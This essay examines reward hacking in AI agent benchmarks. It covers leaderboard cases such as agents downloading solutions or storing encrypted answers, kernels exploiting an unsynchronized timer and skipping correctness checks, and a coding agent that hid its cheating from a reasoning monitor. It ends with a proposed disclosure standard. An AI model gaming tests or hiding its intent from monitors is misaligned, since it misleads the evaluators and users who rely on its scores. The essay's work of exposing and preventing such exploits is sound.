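*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses planted exploits that a program can detect automatically, which avoids an AI judge's errors on those exploits. An agent may still find a loophole that nobody planted, so a low rate of detected exploits does not prove honest work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors with human review on programming problems: a language model judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. For an ablation, a team could combine a planted exploit with a judge, then run its system with and without the safeguard on the same tasks.

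### When the guardrail becomes a target

People or training processes can learn to game a guardrail metric too. The crude ways are easy to spot. A robot that stays still in a safe place commits no safety violations, and a model that never answers makes no errors. These tricks fail if the system must also do well on the headline metric, which is why Spotify's rule includes a success metric.

Training directly on a guardrail does more serious damage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimization, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions, so the monitor missed much of the cheating. A table whose second column reported how often the monitor flagged cheating would have made the safeguard appear to work.

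Using the metric only to decide on releases still applies some pressure, though far less. If a version's true exploited share is exactly at the margin, a test at the 5% level passes it 5% of the time. If a team submits ten such versions and tests each on fresh runs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The error rates in Schultzberg and colleagues' rule hold for a single decision, so a team that keeps trying should report how many versions it tested.

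Held-out checks are the first defence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 labelled runs. METR released 7,179 and withheld the rest, which come from 234 tasks absent from the public set. Somebody who tunes a monitor on the public runs can't fit it to the withheld ones. Private tests offer less protection with repeated use, however. A developer that learns its private score after every release and adjusts its training in response is optimizing for that test without ever seeing a question.

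Evaluators can slow this down by replacing some scenarios each time or planting a different exploit in the same task. The new exploits should differ in kind, because the coding models described earlier kept exploiting one loophole after researchers had closed two others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* similarly checks whether a warning in the prompt also prevents exploits it does not mention. When scenarios are replaced, however, a change in the rate may come from the new scenarios rather than the model. Evaluators can estimate how much harder or easier the new set is by running a few older models on both sets.

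Human audit costs the most of the three and is the hardest to game, provided the reviewers know what to look for. Many ChatGPT users rated the sycophantic answers highly, so auditors need to know the task and check whether the agent did it by permitted means, rather than whether they like the result. If they read 100 randomly chosen passes and find no exploits, the 95% upper bound on the exploited share of passes is still about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 passes with no exploits.

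## How leaderboards concealed exploited scores: the documented cases

A developer can read a sample of its model's passing attempts before deciding whether to release it, but the people who run a public leaderboard often receive only a score, which doesn't show how the system earned it.

An entry can rank too high for four reasons. The model may exploit a task, for instance by downloading the solution. The submitter's harness may supply answers or extra resources that other entrants lack. The benchmark may accept work that doesn't solve the task. Or the developer may privately test many variants and submit only the best. Not all of these involve dishonesty, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

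### The timeout dispute at Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench ranks agents by how many command-line tasks they complete. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. The benchmark's team then noticed that the company had replaced the time limits with a flat 30 minutes per task. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that this gave the agent more time on 75 tasks, the same time on two and less on three. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, so OB-1 usually had six times as long as its rivals.

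The team replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new submission. It wrote that OpenBlock had acted in good faith and not realized that the change made its results not comparable with others. A day later, the team announced that OB-1 had resubmitted with the correct limits and again had the highest score. The extra time may have added points to the original score, but OB-1 could apparently rank first without it.

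Terminal-Bench also clarified its documentation, wrote a checklist for approving submissions and planned an optional validation step for agents whose developers provide reproducible submissions. These measures help entrants who misunderstand the rules but do less to stop those who break them on purpose.

### Answers supplied by the harness

In a later notice about version 2.0 of its leaderboard, Terminal-Bench described three agents that had obtained answers. In one of them, OB-1, OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the program file. Terminal-Bench removed the agent, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.

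Another agent, QuantFlow's Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow said it had accidentally left this step in when adapting its own testing code for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot and invited the company to resubmit. The third agent, from ForgeCode, begins by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and Terminal-Bench set those runs' scores to zero.

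The notice gives no before-and-after scores, so the effect on the ranking is unclear. It also omits when OpenBlock began storing solutions, which leaves open whether OB-1 had earned the first place it regained in September 2025.

Terminal-Bench treated ForgeCode more leniently because it distinguishes reward hacking from cheating. It defines reward hacking as a model finding a loophole, and scores that run zero. It defines cheating as a submitter altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. For cheating, Terminal-Bench immediately removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organization may submit again.

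Under the new rules, submitters must provide a trajectory, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, for every run that passed. An AI judge reads every trajectory. Submitters can challenge its findings, and Terminal-Bench plans to publish the judge so that submitters can check their runs before uploading them.

Scoring exploited passes as zero, which is also METR's usual rule, cancels the gain from an exploit that the judge catches but adds no penalty. Suppose that an agent would solve a task honestly with probability p, and that it knows an exploit that always works but that the judge detects with probability s. The exploit has the higher expected score whenever

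1 − s > p.

If s is 85%, which is within the range METR found for its best monitors, exploiting raises the agent's expected score on every task it would solve less than 15% of the time. Those hard tasks are also the most likely to separate the top entries. Publishing the judge lets a dishonest submitter find out which exploits it misses.

Submitters also supply the trajectories. ForgeCode's records would show the agent downloading a solution, but an agent with solutions hidden in its program may appear to write the right answer quickly. Rerunning it on the same tasks would not expose this, because the stored solutions would work again, but running it on new tasks written after the submission would.

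### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Exploits by the system itself caused much larger errors in research on GPU code. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels. Researchers score an AI-written kernel by its speedup, which is how many times faster it runs than a reference version, usually one in the machine learning library PyTorch. Unlike a pass rate, a speedup has no upper limit, so a few exploited results can dominate an average.

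In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company already knew the system could cheat. It had thrown out some early results after finding that the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

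Sakana had missed another exploit. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits its discovery to a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized, tightened its tests and promised a revised paper.

The only replacement figure from that time is rough. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha, citing preliminary results, expected the true gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which means 1.1 to 2 times PyTorch's speed.

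The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September. It introduced a new benchmark because existing ones had "exploitable loopholes". The abstract includes the claim that the system's kernels outperform PyTorch's in practical applications, but no average speedup. Sakana admitted the error in the same month as the announcement, but took about seven months to publish the revision.

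### CUDA-L1's timing loophole

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) later made a similar correction to *CUDA-L1*, in which they trained a language model to write faster kernels for the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark. The original abstract, which the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* still shows, gave an average speedup of 17.7× and a peak of 449×. The version of August 5, 2025 lowered these to 3.12× and 120×.

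Most of the difference came from the timer. A GPU can work through several queues of operations at once, called streams. KernelBench timed only the main stream, so a kernel that moved its work to another stream seemed to finish early. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 kernels did this, which produced an overall measured speedup of 18×. If the other 168 averaged the corrected 3.12×, the 82 must have averaged about 48×. The fix was to make the timer wait for every stream.

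More careful measurement of the same quantity would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues describe running each candidate for 30 minutes, long enough for at least tens of thousands of repetitions. They reran any kernel with a speedup above 3× on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results agreed within 10%. These precautions reduce noise, but an exploit that works on one GPU also works on another. The original abstract reported average speedups of 13.9× to 19.0× on five other types of GPU.

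The paper's ablation table compares training stages and ways of choosing examples, but none of its rows removes a safeguard against reward hacking. The closest equivalent is in the text, where the average with the faulty timer is 18×. That figure would have been by far the highest in the table and might have been printed in bold.

The corrected average can also mislead, because the median speedup is only 1.42×. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a post by the developers, describes the kernel behind the 120× peak. The kernel skips the entire computation if a certain setting equals zero, as it apparently does in the test. Whether this is a clever optimization or another exploit depends on whether anybody needs the kernel for other values of that setting. Without this kernel, the average would be about 2.65×.

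A large speedup can also be legitimate and still overstate how good the system is. To multiply by a diagonal matrix, one reference program first builds the full matrix, which is nearly all zeros. CUDA-L1's version scales each row directly and runs 64 times as fast, mostly because the reference program is wasteful. Sakana had reported a 57× speedup on the same kind of operation.

On the Hugging Face page, one of the outside testers reported several faults, including the unsynchronized timer, weak reference programs and cached results that passed the correctness check. On five randomly chosen problems, the tester found speedups below 1.5× after correcting the measurement and removing optimizations that PyTorch already offers. Five problems are too few to establish an average, but the result is close to the corrected median. The developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added comparisons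 with stronger versions of PyTorch.

It is unclear when the team learned of the loophole. The revised paper lists it among exploits that the team identified "during our initial training procedure", and DeepReinforce's post calls the resulting speedups "entirely fake". Taken literally, the paper's wording means the team knew about the loophole when it published an average speedup of 17.7×. The team may also have learned of it from outside testers and rewritten the passage without making the order of events clear. The post adds to the confusion because it gives the corrected figures under the date of the first submission, July 21.

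*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's own developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists timing errors among several recurring exploits and warns that new ones emerge after each repair and are often harder to detect. Scoring the finished code on tasks that the agent never had access to can catch exploits that nobody has anticipated. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for GPU kernels and other algorithms.

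### IQuest-Coder's revised score

The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the fixes in the project's Git history. Sealed harnesses now prevent this by deleting later commits.

The corrected score was 76.2%, only about five points lower than the original. Counting the copied answers as failures would have given about 61%. The difference suggests that the model solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself once it could no longer reach the answers, much as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's comparison. The original score was still wrong, and five points can move an entry many places on a leaderboard where the top entries are a point or two apart.

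Nothing in this account suggests that the developers wanted the model to read the history. A team that inherits a test environment can easily overlook that history, and anybody who reads the transcripts can find the evidence.

### The Berkeley audits

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported in April on an agent built to test how many benchmarks it could score well on without solving any tasks. It solved none, yet scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

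In May, Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, published BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. A coding agent studies how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for eight known kinds of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it to see what score it gets. These flaws include letting the agent being tested share an environment with the grader, leaving reference answers within that agent's reach, and trusting output that it can alter. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task.

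Wang and colleagues required each exploit to run through the benchmark's official procedure and to use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. They ruled out altering the agent in advance, which they regard as cheating by the submitter. The results therefore show that a model could exploit the benchmarks without help from a dishonest developer, but not that any ranked model did. BenchJack also studies the benchmark's code before it starts, which an agent under test normally can't do, so the agent would usually have more difficulty finding the same exploit.

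The team then alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks open to exploitation fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but KernelBench's history suggests that another attacker might find some.

Flaws in a benchmark can also make scores too low. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). A defect that affects all entrants similarly can distort every score and still leave the ranking mostly right. The OB-1 and ForgeCode cases matter to a leaderboard, even though they are few, because an exploit that only some entrants use changes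 the ranking.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, had been the standard test for coding models since OpenAI released it in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

Many tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

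Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions can pass, which reverses its finding. OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so its sample was likely to include overly strict tests and unlikely to include overly lenient ones. For the same reason, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

The other reason is that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

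Flawed problems and memorized repairs make each other worse. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, had serious faults. If nobody could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the unstated details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the unstated parameter that the tests required from a project's release notes.

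Later scores fit this explanation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5. Even if the model passed every sound problem, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty ones to reach that score. It may have remembered the repairs or become good at guessing what the tests required, or OpenAI may have exaggerated how hard those problems were. We can't tell which from the score alone, so score differences between top models are now weak evidence of differences in their ability to repair software.

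The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That motive may have played a part, but it wouldn't make the finding wrong, and the evidence is as damaging to OpenAI's own model as to the others.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Most of the fault categories again make tasks unfairly hard. But the engineers also judged that the tests for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark) check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass.

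On this same benchmark, Cursor found Opus 4.8 retrieving published fixes. Strict tests can therefore make a score too low at the same time as lenient tests and leaked answers inflate it. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the score alone doesn't show how much of that rise was progress.

### Submitting only the best variant

An entry can rank too high even if every pass is legitimate and the tests are sound. A developer who tests many variants in private and submits the best one benefits from luck, as in the earlier example of ten equal versions.

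The effect is larger on a small benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, with one attempt per task, the best of those ten would score about 68% on average, eight points above its true pass rate. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, which leaves less room for luck. Several attempts per task would reduce it further.

Terminal-Bench's trajectories cover only the submitted runs, so they don't show how many variants the developer tried. Li and colleagues supplied this information for one of their choices. Their table gives an average of 3.21× for a more complicated way of selecting examples and 3.12× for the simpler one they adopted, and they report no significant difference. Readers can see that the headline figure is not the highest of the variants.

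### How far incentives explain the cases

Terminal-Bench describes its leaderboard as "a source of credibility" for developers whose agents do well, and Wang and colleagues write that benchmark scores guide investment. Developers therefore have a reason to hide an exploited score, or at least to be slow in correcting it. The cases give limited evidence that they act on it:

| Case | Who found the problem | What the evidence supports |
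|---|---|---|
| OB-1's stored solutions | Terminal-Bench's community | Deliberate concealment |
| CUDA-L1 | Outside testers | Possible delay, depending on when the team knew |
| OB-1's time limits | Terminal-Bench | Missing check |
| Pilot and ForgeCode | Terminal-Bench's community | Missing check, if QuantFlow's account is true |
| IQuest-Coder | Outside researchers | Missing check |
| Sakana | An outside user | Missing check, then a prompt admission |
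| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | OpenAI | Disclosure by a developer |

OB-1 is the only clear case of concealment. Encrypting solutions is a deliberate step, evidently meant to stop others from reading them, whereas a company might upload a folder of tests by accident. The obvious motive is rank, because stored solutions to a public benchmark are useless for any other work. However, hiding an exploit to gain rank is different from discovering an exploit and delaying its disclosure.

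CUDA-L1 is the only case that might involve a delay of that kind, and an innocent explanation fits the evidence equally well. Sakana had more reason than most to keep checking, since it had already caught its system cheating. An impressive result may have made the company less inclined to do so, but its quick admission suggests it was not protecting the claim.

Exploits can occur without competition between developers. Atinafu and Cohen gave two small open models machine learning tasks in which the models could edit the evaluation code. The models weren't competing for a rank and were prompted only to improve the score. Each model tried to alter the evaluation in half of its runs. Those runs were split equally between two agent set-ups, so the attempts may have occurred in every run with one set-up and in none with the other.

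When Atinafu and Cohen scored the runs with a protected copy of the evaluation code, none of the attempted exploits succeeded, but the median running time rose by 25% to 31%. That added time is an ordinary reason to leave out a check. Reading transcripts takes less time and would often be enough. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in its written reasoning.

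The known cases are also a biased sample. Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels, and DeepReinforce released its code, so outsiders could examine their results. OpenAI and Cursor published evidence against their own models. A developer who releases only a score gives outsiders much less to examine, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common concealment is. Unless leaderboards demand the same evidence from everyone, the developers who publish the most also run the greatest risk of a public correction.

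## Disclosure rules: what exists, what is missing and a proposed standard

None of the main rules on AI evaluation requires developers to disclose that a score rose because they removed a safeguard. Several come close, but none of them requires all the information readers would need to interpret a case like the 200-task example.

### The closest existing rules

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist of 16 questions with each submitted paper. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives advice on agents that exploit their tests. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The EU's rules for the most capable models are in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of its Code of Practice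 for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | Closest wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | "error bars, confidence intervals, or statistical significance tests" | Authors must attach it but may answer "no" |
| NIST on cheating | "find and discard samples in which cheating occurs" | Voluntary |
| International Network | "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled, and justify this choice" | Voluntary |
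| EU Code | Evaluations must demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" | Voluntary, as a way to comply with EU law |
| SB 53 | No "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk | Binding |

A paper with an exploited score can get through the NeurIPS checklist even if its authors answer every question honestly. No question mentions ablations or ways of fooling a grader. Answering the question on error bars would add intervals to the 60% and 68% in the example, but no solve rates. The question headed "Safeguards" concerns only the release of models that people could misuse. Under the most useful question, on computing resources, authors should disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. A "yes" means that rows may be missing, but readers can't tell which ones. NeurIPS also instructs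 reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, which gives some protection to authors who print an awkward row.

NIST's advice on cheating covers exploited passes directly but sets no fixed rule for counting them. Evaluators may discard the runs if cheating is rare, and should consider marking them as failures if it is common, but NIST doesn't define "rare" or "common". In the 200-task example, the version without the safeguard ranks ahead if the exploited passes are discarded as rare, but behind if they are marked as failures. NIST also doesn't advise evaluators to publish the number of discarded runs. It disclosed more in its own study, where it published the share of logs with a successful cheat for each benchmark, from 0.1% to 4.8%, and labelled the figures as lower bounds.

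NIST is also drafting broader guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment in January 2026 and describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each task and treats releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice". The researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for any safety evaluation of agents. On a customer service benchmark, their transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested, which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

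The International Network's wording is the closest to what an ablation table needs, but it only requires evaluators to state which setting they used, not to test the other one. The Network also defines safeguards as measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That covers the filters on Fable 5, but not a penalty in training or a block on the grader's folder. Agents are also formally outside the document's scope, although the Network notes that many of its practices apply to them.

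The EU Code comes closest to requiring both rows. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, comparing the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out. However, this applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers compare risks rather than headline scores. The public sees at most a summary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary.

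The reports must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is too few to find most exploits. In the example, 15% of runs without the safeguard are exploited passes, so five random samples would include none of them 44% of the time. With 20 samples, the chance of missing them all falls below 4%.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model, but it doesn't prescribe how to score a test. The law's ban on misleading statements probably wouldn't cover an inflated coding score, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The ban might apply to a developer that cited a filtered model's low score on a hacking test as evidence that the underlying model was harmless.

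### Four published proposals

Most recent proposals concern the benchmark rather than the system being tested. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part.

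OpenAI published the findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra would hold private benchmarks to the same disclosure standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

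An audit trail would have exposed many of the flaws behind the leaderboard cases. But it describes only the test, so a fully audited leaderboard could still list an agent in first place without a note that the agent ran with its safeguard off.

The Agent-Eval Checklist, which Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack, helps designers prevent exploits before anybody runs the benchmark. Its 30 items include keeping the grader outside the agent's environment and testing each task with an agent that submits nothing, since a grader that gives that agent points is faulty. One item also applies to reporting: "Do not silently exclude failed or crashed tasks from the denominator". Extending that item to refused tasks would stop a developer from raising its SRE Bench score by leaving out the tasks where a filter intervened.

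Terminal-Bench has a proposal for what to do with old scores after a benchmark changes. From version 4.0, its three-part version number indicates whether earlier results are still usable. The scheme can be extended to safeguards, as in the last column:

| Part of the version number | Old results | Terminal-Bench's examples | Equivalent change to a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Run again | New tasks, different time limits | Unblocking a folder or the network |
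| Middle | Grade again | A corrected grader, a retuned judge | Changing how exploited passes count |
| Last | Reuse | Documentation fixes | None |

Terminal-Bench puts the removal of reward hacks in the middle row. This works when the grader accepted bad answers by mistake, but less well when the agent went looking for the exploit. In that case, regrading can badly understate what the agent could do without the exploit, as it would have for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. A leaderboard should therefore rerun agents after closing an exploit they used often.

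Version 4.0 also dropped eight tasks, two of them because of refusals. Removing tasks that models refuse makes their abilities easier to compare, but it also removes some of the evidence of how much a filter lowers scores.

Poolside, which develops coding models, has gone furthest in publishing its evaluation runs. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* reports that Poolside released the full trajectories from its final evaluation of Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026. Poolside also screened them with a judge model it had calibrated on human-labelled runs. Appen helped with the screening and sells such services, so it has an interest in praising the practice, but anyone can check whether the trajectories were published. They cover only the final runs, so if Poolside tested other versions first, outsiders can't see how those scored or why the company rejected them.

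### A standard in eight items

Existing disclosure rules do not cover the comparison between a system with its safeguard and the same system without it. The standard proposed below would apply whenever a team has run both versions, whichever scored higher. If it applied only when the safeguard lowered the score, a team could avoid it by not mentioning the run without the safeguard.

1. Print both rows, and run both under the same limits. Leaving out the awkward row is the easiest way to hide the problem, and unequal limits mix two changes into one result. Teams should also report what each version used, since equal limits don't guarantee equal use. Under Terminal-Bench 4.0's flat limit of eight hours per task, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

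2. Name the configuration that ships. For a filtered model, this includes the filter's version and what happens to a request that it flags. A product name isn't enough, as the labels in Anthropic's system card showed. Without this item, a buyer may pay for one row on the strength of the other.

3. Report the pass rate and the solve rate, each with an interval. The solve rate is what most readers want to know, and the pass rate shows how much of the score depends on trusting the grader. The intervals have to allow for repeated attempts at the same task. A 2026 report from NIST tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of the system. On three benchmarks and 22 models, it quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

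4. State how exploited passes count, and give the scores under the other two rules. Both rows must use the same rule. This takes no new runs, and it stops a team from choosing the rule after seeing which one favours its preferred version.

5. Set the guardrail margins before the runs, and publish the date. A margin chosen afterwards can excuse any result. The International Network already considers it best practice for evaluators to settle their research plan before collecting data, so the margin needs only one more line in that plan.

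6. Report how often the detector is wrong, in both directions. Its errors can shrink or even reverse the gap between the two solve rates. The International Network recommends checking judge models against people on a representative sample. Error rates from another benchmark are a poor substitute, because a detector's accuracy depends on the task. NIST found that its reviewing models became much more reliable on hacking puzzles once they could see the intended solution.

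7. Release the trajectories, or deposit them with somebody outside the company who can check them. Every other number in the table depends on how the team read its runs. NIST's own experience shows how much outsiders can learn from them. It found out that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading the transcripts they had posted.

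8. Explain why the team kept the version it kept. If the safeguarded version has the lower headline score, an engineer who later sees only that score will be tempted to remove the safeguard. DeepSeek needed one sentence to explain why it kept its language reward despite slightly worse results. A team that drops a safeguard should write the sentence too, so that readers can judge its reason.

Some items depend on trust more than others. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in items 3 and 4 from the published counts, and the date in item 5 if the team registered its plan publicly. But they can't check item 1 if a team never mentions running the second version. A leaderboard could reduce that problem by requiring each entrant to list the safeguards it used and state whether it tested the system without them.

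### The 200-task example, completed

Here is the earlier table with the missing information added. The counts of passes and exploits are unchanged, and the details of time, margins and review are invented to show what a full report would look like. In this example, a judge model screened all 256 passes, and people read the 40 it flagged and then 60 random unflagged passes from each row.

| | With the safeguard (released) | Without the safeguard |
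|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 tasks, one run each | Same tasks, one run each |
| Time limit per task, and average use | 30 minutes, 14 used | 30 minutes, 9 used |
| Solve rate (exploited passes count as failures) | **59%** (52 to 66) | 53% (46 to 60) |
| Score with exploited passes dropped | 59.6% | **62.4%** |
| Pass rate (exploited passes count as successes) | 60% (53 to 67) | **68%** (61 to 74) |
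| Exploited share of runs | 1% (0.3 to 3.6) | 15% (11 to 21) |
| Guardrail, set before the runs: at most 1 point more exploited passes | Reference | Fails, at 14 points more (9 to 19) |
| Flagged passes that people cleared | 2 of 4 | 6 of 36 |
| Exploits found in 60 random unflagged passes | 0 | 0 |
| Trajectories | Public | Deposited until the maintainers close the exploit |

(The brackets hold 95% intervals. Those for single rates use the Wilson formula, which remains accurate when a percentage is close to zero.)

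Below the table, the team would explain that it released the version with the safeguard because removing the block added 28 exploited passes and, judging by the data, at most about four points to the solve rate.

The four points are the upper end of the 95% interval for the change in the solve rate, so the data don't prove that the safeguard helps the agent solve tasks. The decision depends on the guardrail, because even the lower end of the interval for the exploited share is nine times the permitted rise. Readers who would accept more cheating in return for more solved tasks can see that there is little evidence they would get more solved tasks.

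The last two counts in the table limit how wrong the solve rates can be. With the safeguard on, 116 passes were unflagged. The team read 60 of them and found no exploits, so it can be 95% confident that at most four of the other 56 are exploits. The same calculation for the 100 unflagged passes without the safeguard gives at most three. Each solve rate could therefore be up to about two points too high. Even if four exploits were missed with the safeguard on and none with it off, the solve rate would still be higher with the safeguard, at 57% compared with 53%.

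Both versions had 30 minutes, but the one that could read the grader's tests finished five minutes sooner on average. It may have been faster and scored higher because the safeguard was wasting the agent's time, or because copying is quicker than solving. The exploited share makes the second explanation more likely here, and the trajectories could confirm it.

### Objections to disclosure

The obvious objection is that reading transcripts takes too much time. NIST has far more resources than most research groups, yet it decided that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible for the number of models and benchmarks it had tested. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system of AI reviewers that NIST built instead. In the completed example, people read 160 transcripts, which at ten minutes each is about 27 hours of work for one ablation.

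But the work grows slowly with the size of the experiment. A random sample of 60 unflagged passes gives nearly the same information about the detector's miss rate whether it is drawn from 500 passes or 50,000. If there are too many flagged passes to read, a team can sample those too. Teams can also share the work of finding faults in the benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that checks individual tasks for gaps in their instructions and grading, and one such check benefits every later user of the benchmark. The need for expertise is harder to reduce. A programmer can recognize a copied repair in a few minutes, but a chemist may need most of a day to judge whether an unusual calculation is a shortcut.

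Publishing trajectories could also teach other agents to cheat, because a transcript that contains a working exploit shows how to carry it out and may end up in the next model's training data. Waiting until the maintainers have repaired the benchmark offers limited protection. When Wang and colleagues repaired ten benchmarks once each, almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, leaving the share of vulnerable tasks down by more than half on only four of the ten. The other benchmarks had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place, and a published exploit for one of those would help agents find others.

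This is a good reason to withhold some transcripts, and the standard allows for it by accepting a deposit in place of publication. But it doesn't justify withholding the counts, because a would-be cheat learns almost nothing from "thirty exploited passes", and current agents find most loopholes without help. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check results. They could measure how much the leak in the Git history had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard because the maintainers host submitters' logs. For material that reveals solutions, NIST suggests sharing on request or making automated copying harder.

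Companies may object that trajectories contain trade secrets, such as their prompts, tools and the model's reasoning. Existing rules let them withhold a lot. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. NIST's fallback is for the evaluator to describe the configuration and the method of review. Poolside's release shows that a commercial developer can publish everything from its final runs, although a company with more valuable secrets might choose not to.

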